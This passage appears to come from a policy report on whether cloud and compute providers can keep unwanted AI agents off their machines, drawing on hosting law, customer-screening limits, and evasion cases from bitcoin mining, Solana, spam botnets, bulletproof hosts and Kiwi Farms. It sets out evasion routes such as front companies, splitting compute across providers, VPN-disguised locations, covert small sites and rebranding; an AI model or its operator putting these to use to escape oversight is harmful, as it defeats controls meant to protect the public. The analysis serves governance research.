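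Screening costs money as well. A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is, and often what they want the service for, before the provider serves them. In banking, the most thorough checks can involve commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. A hyperscaler can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of accounts, but smaller providers cannot. The hosting trade group i2Coalition (2024), which filed comments on a US plan for such checks, describes most of its members as small or medium-sized businesses.

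Customers may also dislike being watched. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports the objection that customer checks conflict with privacy rules, and it questions whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be commercially viable. The best-paying customers are often the most secretive. Nanos and colleagues write that frontier AI labs rent bare machines, without the host's software on them, and generally give the neocloud's staff read-only access at most. The labs have good reasons, since their model weights are valuable and many neoclouds have poor security. But a host used to serving customers without looking at their work is less likely to notice when a customer is doing something harmful.

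A cloud provider may also have a stake in the developer it is supposed to check. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties with OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with such close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. The concentration of chips in a few companies makes AI easier to control only if those companies are willing to refuse computing power to their own projects and partners.

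National policy is adding gatekeepers, because many governments want their own cloud companies so that they depend less on American ones. Tech Policy Press describes the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act as setting four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. Heim and colleagues name India, Britain and Japan among the countries building up domestic compute, and they expect self-reliance to reduce interest in common rules. These clouds may also badly need customers, which would give them more reason to take business that others refuse. Delphi Digital estimates that moving work to a local cloud costs 20–30% more than using a global one, often on chips that are a generation old.

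Some governments may go further and use light rules to attract business, as Ireland used low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. These governments would gain more as other countries tightened their rules, like the tax havens Elsayyad and Konrad describe.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks against money laundering. They describe four roles:

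- A securer protects the customer's model weights and data from theft.
- A record keeper stores information about who used which machines, for how long and how intensively.
- A verifier checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their use of the machines matches what they have reported.
- An enforcer limits or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules.

Only an enforcer refuses anyone, but it needs the record keeper and the verifier to know whom to refuse. The securer's job matters to the weakest-link problem because if a thief copies the weights, the developer can no longer keep the model from hosts it does not trust.

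Heim and colleagues based their account of what providers can see on privacy policies, public data and interviews, including six with commercial providers.

| Information | Do hosts collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at the cost of speed |
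| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably at the cost of speed |
| The customer's code, data and model | No, by design | The host normally cannot inspect them |

The last row shows a limit on what refusal can achieve. Hosts can easily close accounts and often do, but Heim and colleagues judged that a host cannot block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. So in practice gatekeepers refuse a customer, not an AI system as the weakest-link objection describes. If the operator of an unwanted agent opens an account through a respectable-looking company, the host may never learn that it is running the agent.

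A host can infer something from the pattern of use. Heim and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs, and it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. If a 5% error rate carried over to a host with 10,000 innocent customers, 500 of them would be falsely accused. In Lo and Zhao's model, such mistakes also reduce the advantage of behaving well.

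Measuring the amount of compute is easier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the calculation a provider would make for each customer:

compute used = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them at 40% utilisation perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a customer running one copy of a model on them continuously would take about 500 years to reach the threshold. The threshold works well enough for training, its intended use, but a check designed to find agents would need a different trigger.

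*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer refused by one provider can also split the work among several others, or across several countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that auditing each customer's compute would probably require providers to share information with one another. Otherwise, a customer using twenty providers might look like a small, unremarkable account to each of them.

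Some chips can now run a customer's code in a sealed area that the host cannot read, and issue a proof of certain facts about the code. Heim and colleagues hope that customers could use this to show, for example, that a model had passed a required test, without revealing anything else. This would help customers who want to prove that they follow the rules. To catch those who don't, a host would have to require such proofs and turn away anyone who declined.

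### What the law requires of hosts

Private hosts can usually refuse a customer under their terms of service, subject to contract and discrimination law. Countries differ more on whether a host must find out who its customers are and whether it must tell the authorities.

The United States came close to imposing a general duty on cloud providers to check their customers. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, compared this with checks other industries already carry out. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful in cyberattacks, and the government could have restricted certain accounts. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial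 Intelligence* explains that the proposal rested on a 2021 order about cyberattacks and Biden's 2023 order about AI.

As far as the public record shows, the proposal never became a binding rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed part of the proposal's legal basis. The proposal would not have covered American customers, and Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority that would have required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused. American hosts are, however, subject to export controls. Since November 2026, these have covered data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS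 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act places its main duties on those who develop and deploy AI systems, not on companies that only rent out chips. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to act on illegal content once they know of it, but forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor customers. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for several hundred H100s, must report their energy use but need not report what their customers do with the energy. The EU's privacy law restricts what hosts may do with personal data, though Heim and colleagues note that it imposes fewer limits on data about companies.

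The European Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor. Its purpose is to stop large providers from trapping their customers, but it will also make displacement easier, which is the move of a refused activity to another provider or country.

Chinese law gives the state more influence over hosts. The Cybersecurity Law requires network companies to obtain users' real identities for many services, and the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist intelligence work when the authorities direct them to. If the government wanted a system kept off Chinese servers, it could order every provider in the country to refuse it, so China's many hosts would act almost as a single gatekeeper. All of those hosts would also be available to a system that the government wanted to run.

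India has gone furthest towards a general customer check. In April 2022 its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) providers to record customers' verified names and addresses and their reasons for using the service, and to keep the records for five years. Several VPN companies that had promised users anonymity, including ExpressVPN, then removed their servers from India and served Indian customers from abroad. Singapore's narrower 2024 amendments to its Cybersecurity Act let the regulator impose security and incident-reporting duties on major cloud and data-centre companies, but do not require those companies to investigate their customers' purposes.

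A host that wants to ask few questions can therefore lawfully do so in several places, including the two largest Western markets. The main American proposals would change this only indirectly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their main duties would fall on AI developers, so a model whose weights are already public would remain a problem for whoever hosts it.

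International agreement is weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still help hosts recognise a dangerous customer whom another host has already turned away, which they otherwise have little chance of doing. But the alerts would have to reach the 200 or so smaller providers as well as Microsoft.

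## Cryptocurrency computing after China's ban and a German host's ban

The weakest-link objection assumes that a customer turned away by one provider or government can take the same workload to another. Two cases from cryptocurrency test this assumption. In 2021 China, which had nearly half the world's bitcoin mining, banned it. In 2022 Hetzner, a German hosting company, cut off a large part of the Solana network. Both times the work moved elsewhere, within months of China's ban and within weeks of Hetzner's.

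Bitcoin miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle by having their machines guess enormous numbers of answers. About every ten minutes, one machine finds a valid answer, adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. Miners use chips called ASICs, which can do only this job, and they need cheap electricity, cooling and an internet connection, much as AI data centre operators do. A valid answer earns the same number of coins wherever the machine is, so miners can work in any country.

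Mining is also unusually easy to measure. Analysts can estimate the network's total computing power, or hashrate, from how fast miners find answers, so they can see roughly how much mining a ban stopped. They usually give hashrate in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a quintillion guesses. Nobody has a comparable measure of unwanted AI workloads.

### China's ban

China's share of the world's hashrate was falling even before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Rauchs (2021) in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. Chinese miners were also used to moving. Every year many took their machines from Xinjiang, where they ran mainly on coal power, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower there was cheap. Over the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%.

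China's government announced the ban in May 2021, and local authorities enforced it over the following months. Bitcoin's global hashrate fell by 38% in June. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, notes that this roughly matched China's share just before the clampdown, which suggests that Chinese miners all stopped at about the same time. The hashrate reached its low of 57 EH/s on 27 June. By 21 December it was back to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022). The ban therefore reduced global bitcoin mining for about half a year.

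Bitcoin's design speeds up this kind of recovery. The network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that new coins appear at a steady pace, however many machines are running. If 38% of the computing power disappears, each remaining machine earns about 60% more coins after the adjustment. The last tax haven in Elsayyad and Konrad's model earns a similar premium, but only by raising its fee.

The table gives each country's share of the world's hashrate. The figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge centre. Those for mid-2026 come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by Luxor, a company that runs a mining pool and trades mining machines.

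| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

These shares exaggerate how much mining had moved by August 2021. If China's 46% had disappeared and no other country had added a machine, the American share would still have risen from 16.8% to 31%, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 15%. The absolute figures are better evidence. American mining grew from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 EH/s in August and 71 EH/s in January 2022. These figures don't show how many of the added machines came from China and how many were new, but that hardly matters for the weakest-link objection, because the same work was being done either way.

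Kazakhstan soon became less welcoming to miners. Its mining peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021, before power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on mining, began to crack down on unregistered miners, and later rationed miners' electricity. By mid-2026, the country had dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

### Miners who hid their location

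The near-zero figure for China in August 2021 was almost certainly wrong. In September, China's reported hashrate jumped to 30 EH/s, or 22% of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month to explain the jump, and think it more likely that many Chinese miners had kept operating in secret, disguising their location at first and then growing less careful.

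The disguise worked because the researchers locate miners by their internet addresses. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share out the coins. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, three or four pools look up the addresses of the miners who connect to them, add up the computing power by country and send Cambridge the totals. These pools have covered between 32% and 38% of the network, and the researchers assume that the rest is spread across countries in the same way. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a VPN in Germany counts as German. In August 2021 Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 9% of the network's computing power, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

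They think the distortion is usually moderate. Routing traffic through another country delays a miner's answers, and a late answer may earn nothing, so miners normally prefer a nearby connection. But after a sudden ban, hiding their location is worth the delay, so the estimates are least reliable when people most want to know whether the ban is working.

False locations change the countries' shares but not the world total, so the 38% fall in June was real. The cause of the recovery is less clear. Rauchs interpreted the 20% rebound in July and August as a sign that miners had set up some of their Chinese machines abroad, but some of it may have come from miners in China switching their machines back on. According to the Cambridge figures, the network gained about 67 EH/s between August and January. The United States gained 28 EH/s and China 40, while the rest of the world lost slightly. Much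 of China's gain was probably mining that the August figures had attributed to other countries. Even so, miners who never left China contributed a large part of the recovery.

Hiding would give AI developers a second way around a refusal, besides moving to another country. A government that bans a workload must be able to find it on its own territory. China has a powerful state and mining uses a great deal of electricity, yet the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes underground miners escaping notice by spreading out over small sites and using off-grid power. Sixteen AI chips in a rented room would be far harder to find than a mining operation.

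### Mining under bans since then

Covert mining has continued in China. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported an estimate of 145 EH/s for late 2025, and Philpot gives 115 EH/s for mid-2026. Before the ban, China had 46% of a network of about 195 EH/s, or about 90 EH/s. So China now has more bitcoin computing power than it had when mining was legal, though it may have fewer machines, since newer ones make far more guesses than older ones. The whole network has grown even faster. It passed 1,000 EH/s again in October 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026). The ban therefore looks fairly successful if judged by China's share of the world's mining, but not if judged by the amount of mining in China.

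Philpot attributes part of an 8% fall in Chinese mining over the past year to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. Outsiders can confirm little about what happens there. TheEnergyMag heard from people in the machine trade about large deliveries to Xinjiang during 2025 and found anonymous posts about raids in which authorities seized hundreds of thousands of machines, but it could verify neither.

Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, but its hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s in a quarter. This is probably because the state itself runs most of the country's mining, on power the grid cannot use, while it cracks down on private miners. Anyone counting the governments that refuse to allow an AI workload would also have to check whether those governments run it themselves.

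Iranian mining collapsed because it lost reliable power, which miners need even when they can evade a rule. It dropped from about 9 EH/s to 2 after American and Israeli strikes on military and energy sites in February 2026 left the grid unstable, and it had not recovered by mid-2026.

### Hetzner and Solana

Solana uses voting instead of a guessing contest. Computers called validators check transactions and vote on them, and each validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, which is the amount of Solana's currency that holders have assigned to it. Validators need powerful servers but no special chips, and most operators rent their servers.

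Many of them rented from Hetzner, even though its terms prohibited mining, staking and related uses, as the company had said publicly in August 2022. On 2 November it blocked the Solana validators on its servers. The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access* reported that more than 1,000 validators, with 22% of the network's stake, were offline. ForkLog reported that Sam Padilla, who had been tracking where Solana's validators were, estimated that Hetzner had about 40% of them. The network kept running because a third of the stake must be lost to halt it.

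The Solana Foundation (2023) says that nearly all the validators were running again at other data centres within a few days, and that almost all the stake was back within a few weeks. The foundation promotes the network, so it has an interest in making it look robust, but independent researchers came to a similar result. In *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly validators shared the work of adding to the ledger. The network was as spread out as one with about 440 equal validators before the cut-off, and as one with about 340 in the ten days after it. They estimate that it took 49 days to recover. They calculated this by dividing the initial drop by the average daily improvement, which assumes a steady recovery.

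Hetzner's former customers had other hosts readily available. Solana executives publicly urged them to move to a provider that welcomed cryptocurrency, according to CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach*. They may have paid more after moving, since an operator interviewed for *Decentralization* (2025) called Hetzner "really hard to compete with" because it was both cheap and reliable. Even so, few of them stayed offline for long.

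Hetzner enforced its rule selectively. The same terms also prohibited Ethereum, a larger network, but Hetzner did not cut off Ethereum's validators. Two years later, *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) found that Hetzner was still among the largest hosts of Ethereum computers. Terms of service are therefore a poor guide to the refusal rate, since a survey of them would have counted Hetzner as refusing both networks.

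The ban by Hetzner alone was not enough to stop Solana, and Hetzner's competitors gained customers from it. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on blockchain decentralisation, found that three companies together hosted more than half of the network's stake. If all three had banned Solana at once, it would have halted, at least until its operators found other servers.

### How well the comparison fits AI

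Solana recovered faster than Bitcoin partly because its operators could install the same software on another rented server, whereas China's miners had to ship heavy machines and find somewhere with enough power. The shocks also differed, as Hetzner cut off a fifth of Solana's stake in a few hours, while China's ban removed about two-fifths of Bitcoin's computing power over several weeks. An AI operator could copy a model's weights to a new host as easily as Solana's operators moved their software, but would also need available AI chips there. Finding sixteen chips might take days, but a customer who had been using 100,000 might find no other provider with that many to spare.

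Ju and colleagues offer some evidence that the effect of a ban depends on the type of chip. In 2021 people mined Ethereum mostly on GPUs, the same broad family as the chips that run AI. After China's ban, Ethereum's hashrate fell by 26% from its peak and Bitcoin's by 51%. Bitcoin mining also became more concentrated for over six months, while Ethereum mining hardly did. Ju and colleagues attribute the difference to flexibility, because a miner can resell a GPU, put it to other work or rent one in the cloud, but can use a bitcoin ASIC only for mining. If they are right, AI workloads would move more easily after a ban than bitcoin mining did. This is weak evidence, because it comes from two networks and one ban, and less of Ethereum's mining was in China to begin with, although the researchers adjust for that.

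The top AI chips are also much scarcer than mining machines were. Like AI chips, mining hardware came from a few makers, and *SoK* cites reports that four firms controlled 98% of the market between 2017 and 2019. These firms could perhaps have limited mining everywhere by refusing to sell, but they had no reason to turn away buyers outside China, and China's ban did not require them to. The United States restricts who may buy or rent advanced AI chips, so an AI customer refused elsewhere may find a country that is willing to host it but lacks the hardware.

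Other countries also wanted the miners. American states such as Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had cheap electricity and space, and some passed laws to attract the industry. No group of governments had agreed to stop bitcoin mining, and China was not trying to stop it worldwide. The ban is therefore good evidence that an activity refused in one place moves to wherever it is welcome, but poor evidence about what would happen if most governments wanted to refuse it.

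Many mining companies are now moving into AI. Philpot reports that publicly traded miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and that some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue from this work. A country that took in miners after 2021 may therefore already have the sites and power lines to run AI workloads, if it can get the chips.

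## Web hosts that cut off a spam network and a harassment forum

China and Hetzner each acted alone, so their cryptocurrency bans don't show what happens when several gatekeepers refuse the same customer. Internet companies have done this in two well-documented cases. In 2008 two network operators disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled much of the world's spam, and spam fell sharply the same day. In 2022 about ten companies withdrew their services from Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, but it was back online within weeks with about half its former activity.

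### Two network operators and the world's spam

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In 2008 botnets sent most of the world's spam. The infected computers were in homes and offices in many countries, but far fewer servers controlled them. eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* quotes security researchers who found that McColo hosted the control servers of three of the most prolific spam botnets, Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock. Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) reports that researchers believed botnets run from McColo sent more than 75% of all spam.

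Complaints to McColo had achieved little. Claburn (2008) reported in *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* that Brian Krebs, a *Washington Post* journalist, spent four months gathering evidence from security companies and then took it to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two firms that connected McColo to the internet. Both firms cut McColo off on 11 November 2008.

The people who received the spam could not have taken McColo offline. There were hundreds of millions of them, each lost only a little time or money, and none had a contract with McColo. They could ask it to drop a customer, but that customer was paying McColo. Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric carried all of McColo's traffic, so by ending their contracts with it they could disconnect every control server without finding out which customer ran it. Once a national newspaper was asking questions, McColo's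 fees were probably worth less to them than their reputations.

Many other operators could have connected McColo, however, and it soon found one. According to Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, McColo got back online on 15 November through a reseller of capacity on the European network Telia. The botnets started sending spam again, but Telia cancelled the connection within hours. McColo therefore stayed offline only because a third operator also cut it off. The publicity probably helped, since any operator McColo approached could have read about it in the news.

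An upstream supplier's refusal is powerful but crude. Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric cut off all of McColo's customers, including any honest ones. A chip supplier that set conditions for cloud companies could also affect thousands of customers it had never examined.

### How far spam fell, and for how long

Estimates of the fall in spam range from about 40% to 75%. Claburn reported a 60% drop, from 30.1 spam messages a second in the previous month to 11.9 in the day after the cut-off. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) cites the email security company IronPort for a fall of more than 40%, while Linux Pro Magazine's *Silicon Valley Spam-Slinger Knocked out Cold* cites the same company for a fall of as much as 75%. Each company that measured spam saw only the mail that reached its own systems, and its estimate also depended on the earlier period it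 chose for comparison.

Recipients did not benefit equally. Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge studied the mail arriving at a medium-sized British internet provider in the weeks before and after the cut-off. He confirmed a large drop in spam, but Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reports that he also found some filtering methods worked less well afterwards, because the cut-off had removed a disproportionate amount of the spam they were good at catching. Müller and colleagues' pesticide comparison predicts a similar effect, although here the mix of spam changed at once, before any spammer had time to adapt.

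Spam returned to its old level in less than three months, even though McColo itself never recovered. On 7 February 2009, Hines (2009) concluded in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* that attacking spam at its source works, but not for long. If spam fell by 60% and then climbed steadily back to its old level by that date, the cut-off prevented about 26 days' worth of ordinary spam, which is a good result from two companies' decisions.

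Disconnecting McColo left the infected computers infected, and spammers could infect more. They only needed a new host for their control servers, which take little hardware. Refusing an AI workload would do more immediate damage, because the workload runs on the host's chips and the customer would have to replace all of them. Spam also fell unusually far because three big botnets had their control servers at McColo. The shutdown gave spammers good reason to spread their servers across more hosts.

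### Hosts that advertise their tolerance

Since the mid-2000s, some hosting companies, known in the trade as "bulletproof" hosts, have sold their willingness to ignore complaints. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes hosts that set permissive rules, base themselves in countries unlikely to act, and put layers of resellers between themselves and their critics. They are the clearest real example of holdouts. They once relied mainly on their own machines, but many now rent capacity from ordinary cloud companies.

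In 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia began to sanction such hosts jointly. A sanction binds everyone under a government's jurisdiction, so American hosts, banks and network operators, for example, may not do business with a company on the US list. This is much closer to one shared rule than to hundreds of separate refusals, but it covers only the companies and people that the government names.

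The three governments sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host, in February 2025. In a US State Department announcement, *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*, Bruce (2025) accused it of supporting LockBit, a group that locks up victims' data and demands payment. Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 2025) also sanctioned XHOST, a British front company for Zservers, and six employees. Dutch police took 127 of the host's servers offline soon afterwards, according to the security news site 10alert. Zservers had a safe base in Russia, but some of its machines were in the Netherlands, which was willing to act.

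The allies were less united about Aeza, another Russian host. The United States sanctioned it in July 2025. Britain followed in November, on the day the three countries sanctioned a third host, Media Land, according to Cyprus Mail's *US UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025). The Australian list for that round, in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Sanctions imposed on Russian cybercrime service providers for malicious cyber activity* (2025), includes Media Land, its sister company ML.Cloud and two people, but not Aeza. Three close allies with a shared aim did not sanction the same companies at the same time, so a hundred governments are unlikely to do better.

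### What happened to Aeza and Media Land

Soon after the American sanctions, analysts at the security company Silent Push saw Aeza's infrastructure moving to another network. By November, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*, American officials had concluded that Aeza had rebranded and was using a British company called Hypercore to evade the sanctions. They sanctioned Hypercore too, along with front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan.

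Aeza's network also stayed connected after the sanctions, because other operators went on carrying its traffic under new company names. *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, an investigation by Qurium, a foundation that hosts independent media, traced who had controlled Aeza's internet addresses over time. Antipov (2026) summarises the results in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*. Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses in late 2022. By September 2026, Aeza International and a linked provider called NetCrafters had more than 137,000, and eleven legal entities held over two-thirds of them. Some of this growth came before the sanctions, and Qurium did not show that criminals use all the addresses or that attacks have increased.

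Media Land fared worse, though probably not because of the sanctions. In late April 2026 a customer complained on a criminal forum that its operator's service had been down for days. Intel 471 then found a court record showing that the operator was under house arrest in Moscow in a payment fraud case. Regular customers left. Russia, which had sheltered the host, did far more damage to it in a few days by pursuing a different offence than three foreign governments had done in five months.

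Arrests do not always shut down a web host, however. Russian police detained several of Aeza's leaders in April 2025, according to The Record, but Aeza appointed a new director and kept operating. Media Land's customers may have depended more on one man than Aeza's did.

In July 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Media Land, ML.Cloud and three Russians. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* puts the victims' losses at more than $62 million and alleges that Media Land also ran infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. No court has tried these charges. If they are correct, Media Land relied on data centres in some of the countries that were trying to stop it.

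In October 2026 the FBI seized the web address of Virtualine, another bulletproof host (US Department of Justice, *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, 2026). According to Martin's *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (2026), Virtualine had advertised on criminal forums and had received complaints from authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia. Losing its web address makes a host harder for customers to find but does not by itself shut down its servers.

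Demand has outlasted the suppliers, and Intel 471 describes a market in which newcomers are replacing a few dominant hosts. American agencies seem to expect the customers to keep moving and want to influence where they go. The agencies issued a guide with the November 2025 sanctions to push criminals towards ordinary hosts that answer complaints and police requests. That shift would be a success because these hosts are willing to refuse the activity.

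### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have harassed feminists, transgender people, disabled people and others, often by publishing their personal details. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) examines what happened when internet companies tried to remove the forum.

Hundreds of hosting providers had banned the forum between 2014 and 2019, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had cut it off in 2016, but posting continued to grow. The forum needed only one willing host and another company to protect it from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding. Anyone can buy such an attack for as little as $10, so a site with many enemies needs this protection to stay online. Cloudflare, an American company that handles a large share of internet traffic, had provided it for years.

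In August 2022 a forum member falsely reported to police in Ontario that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers raided her home. On 22 August she began a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare at first defended its policy of leaving such decisions to the courts, but it dropped the forum twelve days after the campaign began, citing an immediate threat to life.

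- On 3 September, Cloudflare ended its protection. The forum moved to a Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, which dropped it two days later.
- On 15 September, a third protection company, DiamWall, withdrew, as did the provider of one of the forum's web addresses. The forum went completely offline from 19 to 26 September.
- On 27 September, the forum returned.
- On 23 October, Zayo, one of roughly 15 operators at the top level of the internet, blocked it. Others at that level also refused its traffic at times, and the forum was offline for another week.
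- On 30 October, the forum returned again, this time for good apart from brief interruptions.

This was probably the broadest effort internet companies had ever made against a single site. It kept the forum completely offline for about two weeks in total.

### What Vu and colleagues measured

Vu and colleagues had been collecting the forum's public posts for years, so they could compare the community before and after the cut-off. They had 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users, from January 2013 to the end of 2022. To see where people went, they added 4.6 million posts from a rival site, Lolcow Farm, and 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels. They also used 11,076 campaign tweets, the public statements of four companies, and estimates of visits to the forum's six main web addresses.

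Vu and colleagues compared daily activity before and after 3 September with a statistical test that ranks the days from quietest to busiest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect on daily posts was −0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen day after the cut-off had fewer posts than a randomly chosen day before it about 19 times out of 20. The days when the forum was down account for part of this effect, but activity stayed low after it returned. Posts, threads and visits settled at about half their former level. The researchers describe active users as roughly halved too, although elsewhere in the paper they put that drop at around 30%.

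Visits to the forum's addresses rose at first, doubling the day after Cloudflare withdrew as the news made people curious. When the forum went down, discussion moved to Telegram, and most of it came back when the forum did. There was no significant shift to Lolcow Farm. By 22 October, almost all the remaining traffic was again going to the forum's main address.

Committed members were much more likely to stay. Vu and colleagues define core users as the 9% who had written about 80% of the posts. Roughly half of them posted again after the cut-off, compared with 13% of the rest. The paper therefore reports that about 87% of casual users left, but this overstates the effect of the cut-off. The user counts show that the comparison group includes everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of them must have stopped posting years before. The fall in daily activity is a better measure of that effect.

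The core users who remained wrote about 3 posts a day, down from 3.5. Nearly 1,500 newcomers arrived, and for about two weeks their posts scored 2 to 2.5 times as high for toxicity as before.

### Why the effort did not last

Vu and colleagues attribute the forum's survival largely to its owner, who was skilled and determined and was not arrested or otherwise stopped. He had copies of all the content, built his own protection against attacks and eventually hosted the site through a company he had founded. He had also publicly condemned members' crimes, which made him harder to prosecute.

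The campaigners had less stamina. They posted nearly 900 tweets on their busiest day, fewer than 100 a day after a few weeks, and almost none two weeks after that. They largely stopped once the forum went down, when its owner was working hardest to restore it. For a refusal by many companies to hold, somebody has to notice when the customer finds a new company. By the time the forum returned, few people were still pressing the companies to act.

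Most of the companies were also reluctant. Cloudflare and DDoS-Guard thought courts should make such decisions, and DiamWall pointed out that the forum could simply find another provider. Harica, a Greek organisation, was one of only two that issued security certificates for sites on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates, but it postponed the decision a day later after someone wrote to point out how few alternatives the forum had. Harica hesitated because its refusal would have had too great an effect, not because of money.

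Vu and colleagues doubt that court orders against one company after another would work better. The companies reacted to the forum's moves within hours or days, but a government that had to return to court each time might take months. They think governments would do better to arrest or otherwise incapacitate the person who keeps a site running, where the law allows it. Aeza's survival suggests this works less well against a business where someone else can take over.

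### Whether raising the cost is enough

Some officials argue that even if partial refusal cannot end a forbidden activity, it is worthwhile because it makes the activity more expensive and less pleasant. In the announcement of the Media Land indictment, an FBI official said the aim was to make criminals "work harder, take greater risks, and lose the anonymity they depend on".

Both cases support part of this argument. Cutting off McColo prevented a great deal of spam, and Kiwi Farms was still at about half its former size four months after Cloudflare left. Such action may also affect other hosts. Intel 471 reports that one long-established bulletproof host stopped offering its service publicly in mid-2025, possibly because of the action against its competitors, though it could not confirm this. A host that no longer advertises is harder for new customers to find.

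But higher costs alone did little to reduce activity on Kiwi Farms. The site grew more active over years when it had to do without card payments, advertising income and most hosting companies. The owner covered the extra costs, and members hardly noticed them. The companies reduced activity by interrupting the service, because people left in large numbers only when they could not reach the site.

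An AI service with many users could lose them in the same way. If a fraud ring rents out an AI system to other criminals, half of them might go elsewhere after two weeks offline, and some would give up. But an agent that works for a single determined operator has no casual users to lose. If that operator needs only one copy, the extra difficulty may matter as little as it did to the owner of Kiwi Farms.

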